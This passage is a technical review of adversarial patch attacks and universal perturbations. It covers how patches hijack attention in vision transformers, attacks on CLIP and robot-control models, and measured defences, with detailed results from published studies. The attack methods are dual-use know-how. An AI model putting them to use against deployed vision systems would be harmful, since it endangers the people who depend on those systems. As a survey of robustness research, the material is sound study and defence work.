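*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie et al., 2022) explains when one key can attract many queries. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it rises as the key moves in the direction of the query. If the queries form one cluster and the keys another, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from the patch's key, and a single movement raises its score with every one of them. If keys and queries are mixed together, moving the key closer to some queries takes it away from others.

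They tested this in a simplified attention layer. Each token has $d$ random entries with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Multiplying the tokens by $-w$ gives the queries and multiplying them by $w$ gives the keys, so the two clusters lie on opposite sides of zero. The attacker may change each entry of one token by up to $\varepsilon$. Lowering them all by $\varepsilon$ changes the score between this token's key and query $j$ by

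$$\Delta s_j = w^2\varepsilon\,(\mu\sqrt d+n_j)$$

where $n_j$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If $\mu=0$, the score rises for about half of the queries and falls for the rest. If $\mu=1$, $d=64$ and $w=\varepsilon=1$, it rises by about 8 for nearly all of them. Lovisotto and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least 95% of queries gave the token a weight of 0.99 or more. The change needed for this shrank as the weights, the dimension or the mean grew, which agrees with the formula.

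Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. The inputs to their attention layers usually have a nonzero mean, and training makes the query and key weights much larger. In the first layer of ViT-Base, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector to at most 0.8 times its length before training and 61 times after. The increase was smaller in deeper layers, reaching 4.8 times in the sixth.

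An ordinary patch attack may not exploit this weakness fully. The gradient of an attention layer has one part through the values and another through the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller in most layers, though the gap narrowed in the last ones. It is smaller because of the softmax. As a token's score rises, its weight $a$ changes at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is tiny when $a$ is near 0 or 1. For a patch with a weight of 0.5%, this part of the gradient is therefore small even if a much higher score would help the attack.

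The Attention-Fool attack adds a second goal to the usual loss: raising the scores between the patch's key and the queries, measured before the softmax. One version targets all queries, and another targets only the class token's. In the experiment, each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures had a 16 by 16 pixel patch in its top left corner, computed separately for that picture. The table shows accuracy under the class-token version of the attack. DeiT-Base has the same design as ViT-Base but a different training recipe. Momentum means averaging the gradient over several steps.

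| | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | ViT-Base, 384-pixel pictures | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.6% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| PGD | 55.1% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| PGD with momentum and attention loss | – | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% |

On the larger images, the patch covered only 0.17% of the area. The attention loss helped in every case, but momentum made a much larger difference on DeiT-Base. So optimizing the standard loss can produce very effective patches without explicitly targeting attention, although those patches may attract it anyway.

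The benefit of the attention loss mostly disappeared in targeted attacks. With momentum, it raised the success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-Base and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-Base. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses. Another likely reason is that attention only determines how much weight the patch gets, while the patch's value vector has to supply evidence for the chosen class.

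### Patch-Fool

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar attack that also chooses where to put the patch. The attack adds up the attention each square receives in the fifth layer and targets the square with the largest total. Its loss rewards both mistakes and attention to the patch, but it measures that attention after the softmax.

The attention parts of the method contribute little. With one attacked square and the standard loss, DeiT-Base kept 24.8% accuracy when the square was chosen at random and 22.1% when it was the most attended one. Adding the attention loss lowered accuracy to 19.0%, but only when Fu and colleagues removed the part of its gradient that conflicted with the standard loss. Without that step, accuracy was 63.5%. In Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison, which used PGD and a patch fixed in one corner, the Patch-Fool loss did worse than the standard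 loss with momentum, as expected if the softmax weakens its gradient.

Fu and colleagues then varied the strength and concentration of the attack to see when transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. The table shows the accuracy of DeiT-Small and ResNet-50 after the attacks.

| Attack | DeiT-Small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, changes up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One square, changes up to 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
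| One square, changes up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One square, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the picture | 3.6% | 0.2% |

In these results, a transformer is the weaker network when the changes are both strong and packed into one square. The tests vary strength, number of pixels and grouping one at a time, which separates three properties that usually occur together in a patch. But the networks were trained with different recipes, which could explain some of the differences.

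### Networks with the same training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed this problem by training the ResNets with the same recipe as the transformers. They also showed how much the recipe matters. Patches fooled a ResNet-18 on 51.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures when it was trained with one normalisation technique and on 71.1% when a second was added, though its accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same.

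Gu and colleagues paired DeiT-Small with ResNet-50, and DeiT-Tiny with ResNet-18. The first pair is close in size (22 and 25 million weights) and in clean accuracy (79.9% and 78.8%). The tests used only pictures that both networks in a pair classified correctly. Each patch was made for one picture and fitted the transformer's squares exactly. For comparison, they also damaged random squares with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as the effects of bad weather or a faulty camera. The table shows how often each network misclassified the altered pictures.

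| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacked square | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 attacked squares | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 attacked squares | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 32 corrupted squares | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 corrupted squares | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| All 196 squares corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

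Attention can explain both halves of the table because its weights are adjustable. A transformer can give a damaged square little weight, but an attacker can make it give a square more. Targeted attacks also succeeded more often on the transformer, at 24.9% on DeiT-Small compared with 7.4% on ResNet-50.

These results conflict with Patch-Fool on faint patches. When Gu and colleagues limited pixel changes in one square to 8/255, DeiT-Small was still fooled slightly more often than ResNet-50, on 4.1% of pictures compared with 2.9%. Patch-Fool reported that ResNet-50 was much weaker at the same limit, but it attacked the square where each network seemed most sensitive, whereas Gu and colleagues averaged over positions. So the apparent advantage of transformers against faint patches may come from the training recipe or the choice of square rather than from attention.

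A patch's position matters much less for transformers than for convolutional networks. For the ResNets, patches near the centre worked best, even on pictures whose main object was in a corner. For the DeiT networks, success was similar everywhere, even when the object was in the centre. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, moving the patch from the corner to the centre cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1% but hardly changed most of the transformers' results. These findings are consistent with central pixels having more routes through a convolutional network, while attention connects all squares directly.

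### Measuring where the network attends

To check whether patches attract attention, Gu and colleagues measured the gradient of the wrong class's score with respect to each pixel. A patch on one square covers 0.51% of the picture. It contained 0.55% of the total gradient in ResNet-50, close to its share of the area, but 2.21% in DeiT-Small. The largest gradient fell inside the patch in 0.25% of cases for ResNet-50 and 9.63% for DeiT-Small.

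This is weak evidence about the ResNets, because a gradient can be small inside a patch that has a large effect. Even in DeiT-Small, the largest gradient was outside the patch more than 90% of the time. Gu and colleagues therefore also used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each square contributes to the result. In their examples, patches drew attention away from the object. Ordinary corruption in the same place received less attention than the clean square had. Rollout doesn't use the value vectors, so it can show that a token has a large weight but not what information the token passes on.

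A more direct test changed the attention itself. Gu and colleagues divided every score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/T}}$$

With $T=2$, a patch that leads the other tokens by 10 points gets 43% of the weight instead of 99%. This smoothing made DeiT more resistant to patches and rarely lowered its accuracy on clean images, which supports the view that large attention weights are part of why patches work. Smoothing doesn't guarantee protection, since a patch could regain its 99% by raising its lead to 20 points.

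### Alignment with the token grid

An image-specific patch on a transformer stops working if it moves by one pixel. Gu and colleagues shifted patches without recomputing them and measured how often they still fooled the network:

| Shift to one side | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels (one square) | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
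| 32 pixels (two squares) | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |

The transformer multiplies each of a square's 768 pixel values by a separate set of weights. If the patch shifts sideways by one pixel, almost every value is multiplied by the weights for the neighbouring pixel, and one column of the patch falls into the next square, so the resulting token can be completely different. If the patch shifts by exactly one square, the same pixels are multiplied by the same weights, and only the position vector and the surroundings change.

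For DeiT-Small, such a shift cuts the patches' success rate from 61.5% to 8.43%, though Gu and colleagues still call the shifted patches highly effective. Evidently, either a key that attracts attention at one position does not reliably do so at another, or the value that comes with it is no longer the right one.

However, a patch can work without being aligned to the grid. When Gu and colleagues computed patches at random positions, where they could overlap several squares, the patches fooled DeiT-Small on 47.9% of pictures. That rate is lower than for aligned patches, which control every pixel of a token, but well above the 30.6% for ResNet-50. Misalignment therefore harms a finished patch that is moved far more than a new patch computed for the misaligned position.

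### Patches that work without capturing attention

Lovisotto and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether capture is necessary on DETR, an object detector that feeds a convolutional network's feature map into a transformer. They made three kinds of patch that hide objects elsewhere in the picture. One used only the detector's normal loss, one used only the attention loss in the transformer's first layer, and one used both. They then replaced only the token at the centre of the patch with its version from the clean picture. The table shows the detector's average precision with a ResNet-101 backbone and a 64 by 64 pixel patch. Without a patch, it was 54.4%.

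| Patch made with | Patched picture | Patched picture, one clean token restored |
|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Attention loss only | 2.1% | 50.7% |
| Both | 2.1% | 48.9% |

Capturing attention was enough to hide most objects, and nearly all of the damage came from one token out of at least 625. Restoring the same token hardly helped against the normal patch, so that patch did its damage in some other way. The attention-only patch was much weaker with a ResNet-50 backbone, where it left 29.5% average precision. These results apply to a detector whose tokens come from a convolutional network. Hiding an object also only requires the loss of information, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier has to supply evidence for a new class.

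Lovisotto and colleagues found some patches that caused errors in classifiers while barely changing attention in the last layer, though these patches could still have captured attention in earlier layers. MLP-Mixer is stronger evidence that a patch can work without attention. It cuts the picture into the same squares but has no attention, and it mixes information from all squares using weights that do not depend on the picture. In Gu and colleagues' tests, patches fooled it on 31.4% of pictures, about as often as ResNet-50. Directly connecting all squares therefore does not by itself make a network as vulnerable as DeiT-Small. Attention's weights, which change with the picture, are a better explanation for the difference, though Mixer and DeiT differ in other ways too.

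Swin Transformer has adjustable weights but restricts attention to local windows, which shift between layers. It was about as resistant as the convolutional networks, and smoothing its attention helped only slightly. Gu and colleagues suggest that one square cannot dominate because it interacts with different groups of squares in different layers. This resistance may not hold against an attack designed for the architecture. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes such an attack on detectors with deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few positions that the network predicts. One patch shifts these positions towards a second patch, which contains the harmful content.

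Full-image noise can also disrupt attention. *Corrupting Attention* does this with faint noise and without a single token that attracts the rest. *VIP* (2025), an attack that hides a chosen region from models that answer questions about pictures, reduces both the attention weights of the region's tokens and their value vectors. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) directly targets the class token, which the model uses to classify the image. It computes noise that makes this token resemble the one from another picture, without specifying how attention should change.

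### Tokens that attract attention in clean pictures

Many transformers contain tokens that behave a little like captured ones even without an attack. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in a large DINOv2 model, which learns from unlabeled images, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens appeared around the middle layers, mostly in plain background areas, and drew strong attention.

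Long tokens hold little information about their own square. A simple classifier identified the position of 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of long ones. The long tokens were more informative about the whole picture. A classifier given one long token recognised aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative squares as storage. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, the long image tokens disappeared and accuracy hardly changed.

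A long vector that draws attention is therefore not a reliable sign of a patch in these models, and clipping it could remove something useful. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the long tokens in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to fewer than ten neurons. Switching those neurons off lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activity to a different square moved the length and the attention there.

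Jiang and colleagues then moved the long tokens onto squares that contained misleading text, and robustness to that text improved by 43%. These squares now attracted more attention, but the model had overwritten their content with information about the whole picture. Therefore, a large attention weight $a'$ in the formula for one layer is harmful only if $v'$ is harmful or the token displaces information the network needs.

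Later work suggests that attacks can also disturb these normal attention sinks. According to *Robustness Tokens* (2025), attacks on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP greatly reduced the models' largest activations, but the effect was smaller in DeiT-III, which was trained with labels. *Mind the Spike* (2026) deliberately targets the largest activations of image tokens in vision-language models. However, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that other tokens can take over when the usual sinks are missing, so removing one may not be enough. None of these experiments measures how a small patch captures attention, so the best direct measurements still come from the models of 2021 and 2022.

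### Written text that misleads CLIP

Research on text in images gives the most detailed account of how local information reaches the class token. CLIP, the original version of OpenCLIP, classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of class names. Writing "tiger" on an image of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Like a patch, the text strongly changes a small region, but an attacker doesn't have to calculate it.

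Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer of OpenCLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then measured, for each head, what share of the class token's attention to the picture went to squares containing text. The share was unusually large in a few heads, all in the second half.

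To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues ranked all heads by this share and switched them off one by one, for the class token only. They skipped any head whose removal did not help and stopped before accuracy on normal pictures fell by a full percentage point. Removing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 78.6%.

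They also adjusted the selected heads directly. Shifting the class token's attention from the picture to the class token itself reduced the text's effect, and shifting it the other way increased the effect. In one head they examined closely, attention to the picture was usually higher when text was present. The class token apparently serves as a harmless place for the head's attention when the image contains no text.

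Unlike rollout and gradients, these experiments establish a cause, but they apply to optimised patches only by analogy. CLIP was trained on pictures with captions, where reading text in the picture helps, so it has heads for reading. A classifier trained only on ImageNet may have no such heads, and an optimised patch could spread its influence over many heads. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the missing heads, because written text does not lend itself to gradient methods, whereas a patch can be optimised with them.

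### Features linked to text and patches

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features, allow a finer intervention than removing whole heads. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) identified features in CLIP's last layer that were more active when a picture contained misleading text, and added features with similar directions. Suppressing these 495 of the 49,152 features improved accuracy on three collections of text attacks, from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. The uneven gains suggest that the features account for only part of the effect, and the same caution about learned reading applies.

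In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used an optimised patch, but their models control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained the autoencoder on normal activity, then switched the patch on and off and chose the feature whose activity most closely matched the patch's presence. They used a separate detector to determine when to suppress that feature.

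For one of the two models, $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot completed 54.4% of its tasks without a patch and 26.0% when the patch appeared ten times during a task. Suppressing the feature raised the second success rate to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. When the patch was constantly visible, suppression lowered success from 12.4% to 9.0%. The feature seems to contribute to the failure, but most of the damage must have other causes.

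The feature that Horiba and colleagues found may also be a signal for unexpected content in the image, which an optimised patch happens to activate among its other effects. The detector reacted to a square of random noise every time, though rarely to a white or black one. An unoptimised picture of a robot gripper, pasted into the camera image, did more harm than the optimised patch, reducing success to 4.4%. With a detector trained for that picture, suppression raised success to 33.6%.

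## Perturbations that work on any image

A patch like the toaster sticker works on almost any picture, while PGD noise usually works only on the picture it was made for. Some properties that seem to come from a patch's small area or unrestricted pixel values could therefore come from its universality instead. Universal full-image noise helps separate these causes because it is as faint and widespread as PGD noise, but one fixed pattern has to make the model misclassify most pictures.

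### One pattern for most pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal noise in 2016. They define it as a single perturbation $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big]\ge r$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the network gives picture $x$, $\mu$ is the distribution of natural pictures, $\xi$ is the limit on strength and $r$ is the share of pictures that must change label. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current $v$ does not yet change a picture's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result back to the limit if necessary.

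"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports patterns, computed from 10,000 pictures, that shift each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new pictures, depending on the network. With only 500 pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet class, the pattern for GoogLeNet still changed more than 30% of labels. The attack did not aim for any particular label, but the networks assigned most of the altered pictures to a few dominant classes.

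To explain why one pattern can work so widely, the researchers computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many pictures. Most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of directions. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have to be about as strong as random noise must be to change labels, which is at least ten times the strength the researchers used. A random mixture of the 100 main directions fooled one network on 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for random noise of the same strength and 85% for the universal pattern.

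*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) argues that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify images. If so, universal noise should contain information about real classes.

### What changes when noise has to be universal

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal and image-specific noise while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Both kinds were targeted, came from PGD on a ResNet-18, and had a maximum Euclidean length of 6, about half that of noise that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The network sorted ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes, such as "bird" and "truck". For a target class $t$, the attack solves

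$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(x_k+\delta),\,t\big)$$

With $K=1$, this is ordinary noise for one picture. With a large $K$, the pattern also works on pictures outside the set.

When magnified, the universal noise contained recognisable bird heads, car outlines and mushrooms, while the image-specific noise looked meaningless. To test whether these shapes mattered, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares out of each universal pattern, scaled them to the same length, and added each one alone to test pictures. The squares were 80 pixels wide, about the size of a typical adversarial patch. Those that looked most like the target class also produced it most often. So even an attack that can change the whole picture concentrates much of its effect in small regions. The other regions still contribute something. For noise with a limit on each pixel, erasing the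 weakest squares or replacing them with copies of the best ones lowered the success rate.

Universal noise also kept some of its effect after shifts of various sizes, although its training had not included any shifts. Shifting image-specific noise by more than eight pixels reduced its success rate to 10%, the level of chance with ten classes.

Park and colleagues offer an explanation for why universal noise should still work when shifted. If $T$ shifts a picture, then $T(x)$ is also an ordinary picture, so universal noise $\delta$ should work on it. Moving the whole noisy image $T(x)+\delta$ back gives $x+T^{-1}(\delta)$. If shifts mostly don't affect the network's labels, this image should usually get the same label as $T(x)+\delta$, so the shifted noise should work on the original picture. The argument fails for image-specific noise because noise made for $x$ need not work on $T(x)$.

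One might expect noise that people can recognise to teach another network more about the classes. Park and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trains on attacked pictures labelled with the attacker's class and then has to classify normal pictures. Image-specific noise gave 74.5% test accuracy and universal noise only 23.2%. Accuracy was already lower when the noise had to serve just a few pictures:

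| Pictures the noise must serve ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal pictures | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable shapes became obvious only from about $K=64$, well after most of the accuracy had been lost. Universal noise still gave only 27.1% accuracy even when the pictures were similar, all from a single narrow class such as terriers.

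The loss may occur because image-specific noise can include many weak patterns that work only in certain pictures, while universal noise is limited to patterns that work in nearly every picture. This is likelier than the pictures sharing a limited strength, which does not explain the loss. If two pictures split the available length of 6, each would get noise of length 3, but image-specific noise of length 3 gave 76.6% accuracy, far more than the 57.1% for two pictures sharing noise of length 6.

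The low accuracy may also understate what universal noise contains, because the new network could learn to recognise a fixed pattern without learning anything about real birds. In a version with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, training from scratch gave 26.5% accuracy. Training only a last layer on top of an ordinary network's features gave 36.9%, so training from scratch had missed some of the information. That is still less than half of the 78.7% for image-specific noise with the same limit, and using more varied universal patterns hardly helped.

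Universal noise also transferred less well than image-specific noise. Park and colleagues tested both on a second ResNet-18 and on VGG16, counting only pictures on which the attack had fooled the source model. Image-specific noise produced the target class more often on both models, for all ten classes. They conclude that universal noise relies less on non-robust features shared between models. Image-specific noise may also transfer better because it can raise the target's score much further above the other scores, so the target can still score highest on a model whose scores are somewhat different.

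### Whether the pattern overrides the picture

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose that a universal perturbation supplies the features the network responds to, while the picture acts like noise added to them. They ran a network on the picture alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together, recording all 1,000 class scores each time. They then used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none, to measure how closely the scores for the combined image followed those for the picture and those for the perturbation.

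With random noise of standard deviation 0.1, the classifier's scores for the clean and altered picture had a correlation of 0.91. Universal noise aimed at "sea lion" reduced that correlation to nearly 0, and the altered picture's scores correlated with those for the perturbation instead. With image-specific noise, the scores stayed closer to those for the clean picture than to those for the perturbation, even though the label changed.

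One ordinary photograph can override another in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues added two photographs, the scores for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores for one and 0.19 with the scores for the other. Universal noise is unusual because it does this while being almost invisible. Some agreement was also inevitable, since the attack searches for a pattern that gives the same class on every background, although it does not directly control the other 999 scores.

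The comparison with image-specific noise is harder to interpret because the method treats the picture and the perturbation as independent inputs. Image-specific noise depends on its picture and may have no meaning without it, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge violates their assumption. Their result shows that image-specific noise does not work as a separate pattern, but it gives little evidence about which features the noise and the picture form together.

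Universal perturbations computed on photographs from unrelated collections worked nearly as well as those computed on ImageNet's own, but those computed on plain white images or random noise worked less well. This suggests that photographs are not just noise to the perturbation, which apparently has to compete with the structures in them.

The networks may also respond to the noise because of its fine detail. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) combined the fine detail of one photograph with the coarse shapes and colours of another. In the most balanced version, VGG19 recognised 23.1% of pictures from fine detail alone and 16.1% from coarse content alone. When the two were combined, it gave the fine-detail picture's label in 16.0% of cases and the coarse picture's label in 0.9%. Universal noise limited to fine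 detail still fooled the network on 90.1% of pictures, compared with 94.4% without that limit, while smoothing the noise made it much less effective. This may explain how such a faint pattern can override a picture, but not why it leads to one class rather than another.

Measurements inside the networks also indicate that the pattern takes over gradually. In the same experiments on VGG19, the activations for the attacked picture were closer to those for the clean picture than to those for the noise alone only in the first few layers. In later layers, their cosine similarity to the activations for universal noise alone was about 0.75, while the corresponding similarity for image-specific noise stayed near 0 in all layers.

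Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, applied a softmax to each layer's activations and calculated the entropy, which is low when a few entries dominate. Universal noise hardly changed the entropy in early layers of a ResNet-50 but lowered it sharply in late ones. They attribute the drop to a small number of dominant features. However, scaling up all activations by the same factor also lowers this entropy, so a drop could reflect either fewer active features or stronger activations.

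Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned seven networks on pictures altered to have low entropy. The attacks' average targeted success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 2 percentage points. This does not prove that a few features caused the attacks to succeed, because the method resembles adversarial training, which may help for other reasons.

### Whether a patch is a picture of its target

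Patches often resemble their target class too. Karmon and colleagues' universal patches show fur, eyes and sometimes the overall shape of the target, especially when their pixel values stay within the valid range. Brown and colleagues' earlier test with a photograph of a real toaster suggested that resemblance alone is not enough.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tested patches covering one sixteenth of the picture on a ResNet-50. The network's average confidence in the target class was only 0.24% when the patches were shrunken photographs of that class, and 0.18% when they were pieces cut from the centre of such photographs. Confidence split evenly among the 1,000 classes would be 0.1% each.

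Casper and colleagues also made patches designed not to look like their target class. They adjusted the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, rather than adjusting pixels directly. They optimized the patches to make the classifier output the target class across random scenes, positions and distortions. Further loss terms discouraged fine detail and encouraged the patch to look realistic and to resemble some class other than the target. They discarded any patch that the classifier assigned to the target class when the patch was shown alone.

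When the ten best patches were printed and photographed beside nine kinds of object, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%. In simulated tests, patches made with Brown and colleagues' pixel method were the least effective of the seven kinds compared. So a patch can work without being a clear picture of its target, and without depending on fine detail the way universal noise seems to.

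The disguises were imperfect. One patch for "pufferfish" looked like a crane but had some of a pufferfish's colours and texture. Shrinking it to fit into a scene could hide the crane's shape and leave mainly the pufferfish-like parts. This effect would not show up in the network's label for the full-size patch.

Casper and colleagues then used their patches to predict which ordinary objects would cause mistakes. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The traffic light could have this effect without looking like a fly because the bee already provides much of the evidence for one. Their patches for making the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different, which suggests that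 what a patch must contain depends on the scenes it has to change.

These examples show that such combinations exist, but not that they are common. For most of the class pairs, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural objects, and they show the six of 50 pictures with the largest gain in confidence. The patches behind the bee example also had to work only on pictures of bees, which is easier than working on any picture.

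Universal noise can work without depicting anything. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) searched for faint patterns that make a network's output as similar as possible whether the pattern is shown alone or added to a picture. The results look like regular textures. VGG19 classified one as an iguana with nearly 100% confidence, and gave the same label to 93% of pictures when the pattern was added to them. The researchers did not choose the class in advance, so the search could settle on whichever class a texture triggers most easily. Recognisable shapes may become useful when the noise has to produce a chosen class.

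Recognisable shapes do not make universal noise robust. Park and colleagues amplified noise containing faint bird-like shapes, and an adversarially trained network did not respond to it at any strength they tried. Resembling the target to a person is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an attack to work.

### Which properties come from universality

Karmon and colleagues' experiments allow the same comparison for patches that Park and colleagues made for noise:

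| | Faint noise on the whole picture | Strong patch on 2% of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one picture | At chance after shifts of more than 8 pixels | Fails after a shift of 1 pixel |
| Made for any picture | Keeps part of its success after shifts | At least 90% confidence in the target at 83% of positions |

Patches made for one picture fail when moved, despite their small area and strong pixels, so neither property is enough to make an attack tolerate movement. Making noise universal is enough to give it some tolerance. Karmon and colleagues also trained their universal patches at random positions, which may explain why those patches did so well. Park and colleagues' argument about shifts does not require a faint perturbation, so it should also apply to patches. But it covers only changes that are common in ordinary photographs, so a sticker that has to work upside down would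 still need training at that angle.

Universal noise comes to resemble its target even though it can change the whole picture, so a perturbation does not have to be confined to a small area to develop this resemblance. Nor does it have to be confined to override the rest of the picture, since universal noise does that too. In a convolutional network, a patch needs long vectors to override the rest of the picture because its reach is limited, not because it must work on any image.

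Lovisotto et al. and Gu et al. captured a vision transformer's attention with patches made for single images, so a patch doesn't have to work on every image to do this. Their patches concentrated a large change in one or a few tokens. The results of Athalye et al. suggest that unrestricted pixel values also help an attack survive printing and changes of viewpoint.

Universality may also partly explain weak transfer between models. Park and colleagues found that it reduced the transfer even of faint noise covering the whole image, which is neither small in area nor high in strength. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that targeted universal noise changed 35% to 60% of labels on a network from a different family, but produced the target class less than 2% of the time. Restricting noise to part of the image seems to reduce transfer less. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial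 Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) found that 76% of their attacked ImageNet images still transferred when the perturbation covered only a local region. A universal patch may therefore fail on another model partly because it has to work on every image, and not only because it is small.

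## Patches and full-image noise measured side by side

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of how patches and noise change a network's activations, using the same five convolutional networks for both. In late layers, the patch changed the activations along far fewer directions than the noise did. The patch's small area may not be the reason, because the patch was also the only universal attack tested.

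### The networks, attacks and measures

Mikriukov and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of eight classes (four kinds of vehicle, two animals and two fruits). They computed targeted noise to push each picture toward each of the seven other classes, using BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack separately on each of five networks. This gave 42,000 attacked pictures. They also pasted the ready-made "banana" patch of Pintor and colleagues into all 400 original pictures.

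Much of their analysis uses the latent perturbation (attacked minus clean activations), which in a convolutional network is itself a feature map, with one vector of change at each position. They used four measures:

- **Similarity to the clean activations.** This is the cosine between the clean and attacked feature maps, at four depths in each network.
- **Number of directions.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The measure is the share of these components needed to hold, say, half of the variance. A low share means that the changes lie mostly along a few directions.
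- **Effect of single directions.** Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates vectors as sums of a few directions, using no negative numbers. They extracted three directions per attack, moved the clean activations along each one, and let the rest of the network compute the class.
- **Shared directions.** This is the cosine between directions extracted from different attacks.

### What they found

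Under every attack, the activations became less similar to the clean ones with depth, and the drop was steepest in the deepest layers. BIM and PGD reduced the cosine similarity to almost 0.2 in the final layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3. In the early layers, the patch had much the same effect as BIM and PGD, but its similarity then fell less steeply and ended close to that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest noise that causes a misclassification.

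A single cosine for the whole map combines how many positions changed with how much each one changed. Suppose all 49 clean vectors have length 1, and a patch replaces 9 of them with perpendicular vectors of length 4. The cosine is then 0.42. Noise that adds a perpendicular vector of length 2.2 at every position gives about the same cosine, even though the patch leaves 40 positions unchanged.

The PCA results separate the attacks more clearly. The table leaves out BIM, whose results nearly match those of PGD.

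| Network (components in the layer) | PGD, half the variance | Carlini–Wagner, half | Patch, half | PGD, 90% of the variance | Carlini–Wagner, 90% | Patch, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 8.6% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 19.6% |
| SqueezeNet (512) | 8.9% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% |
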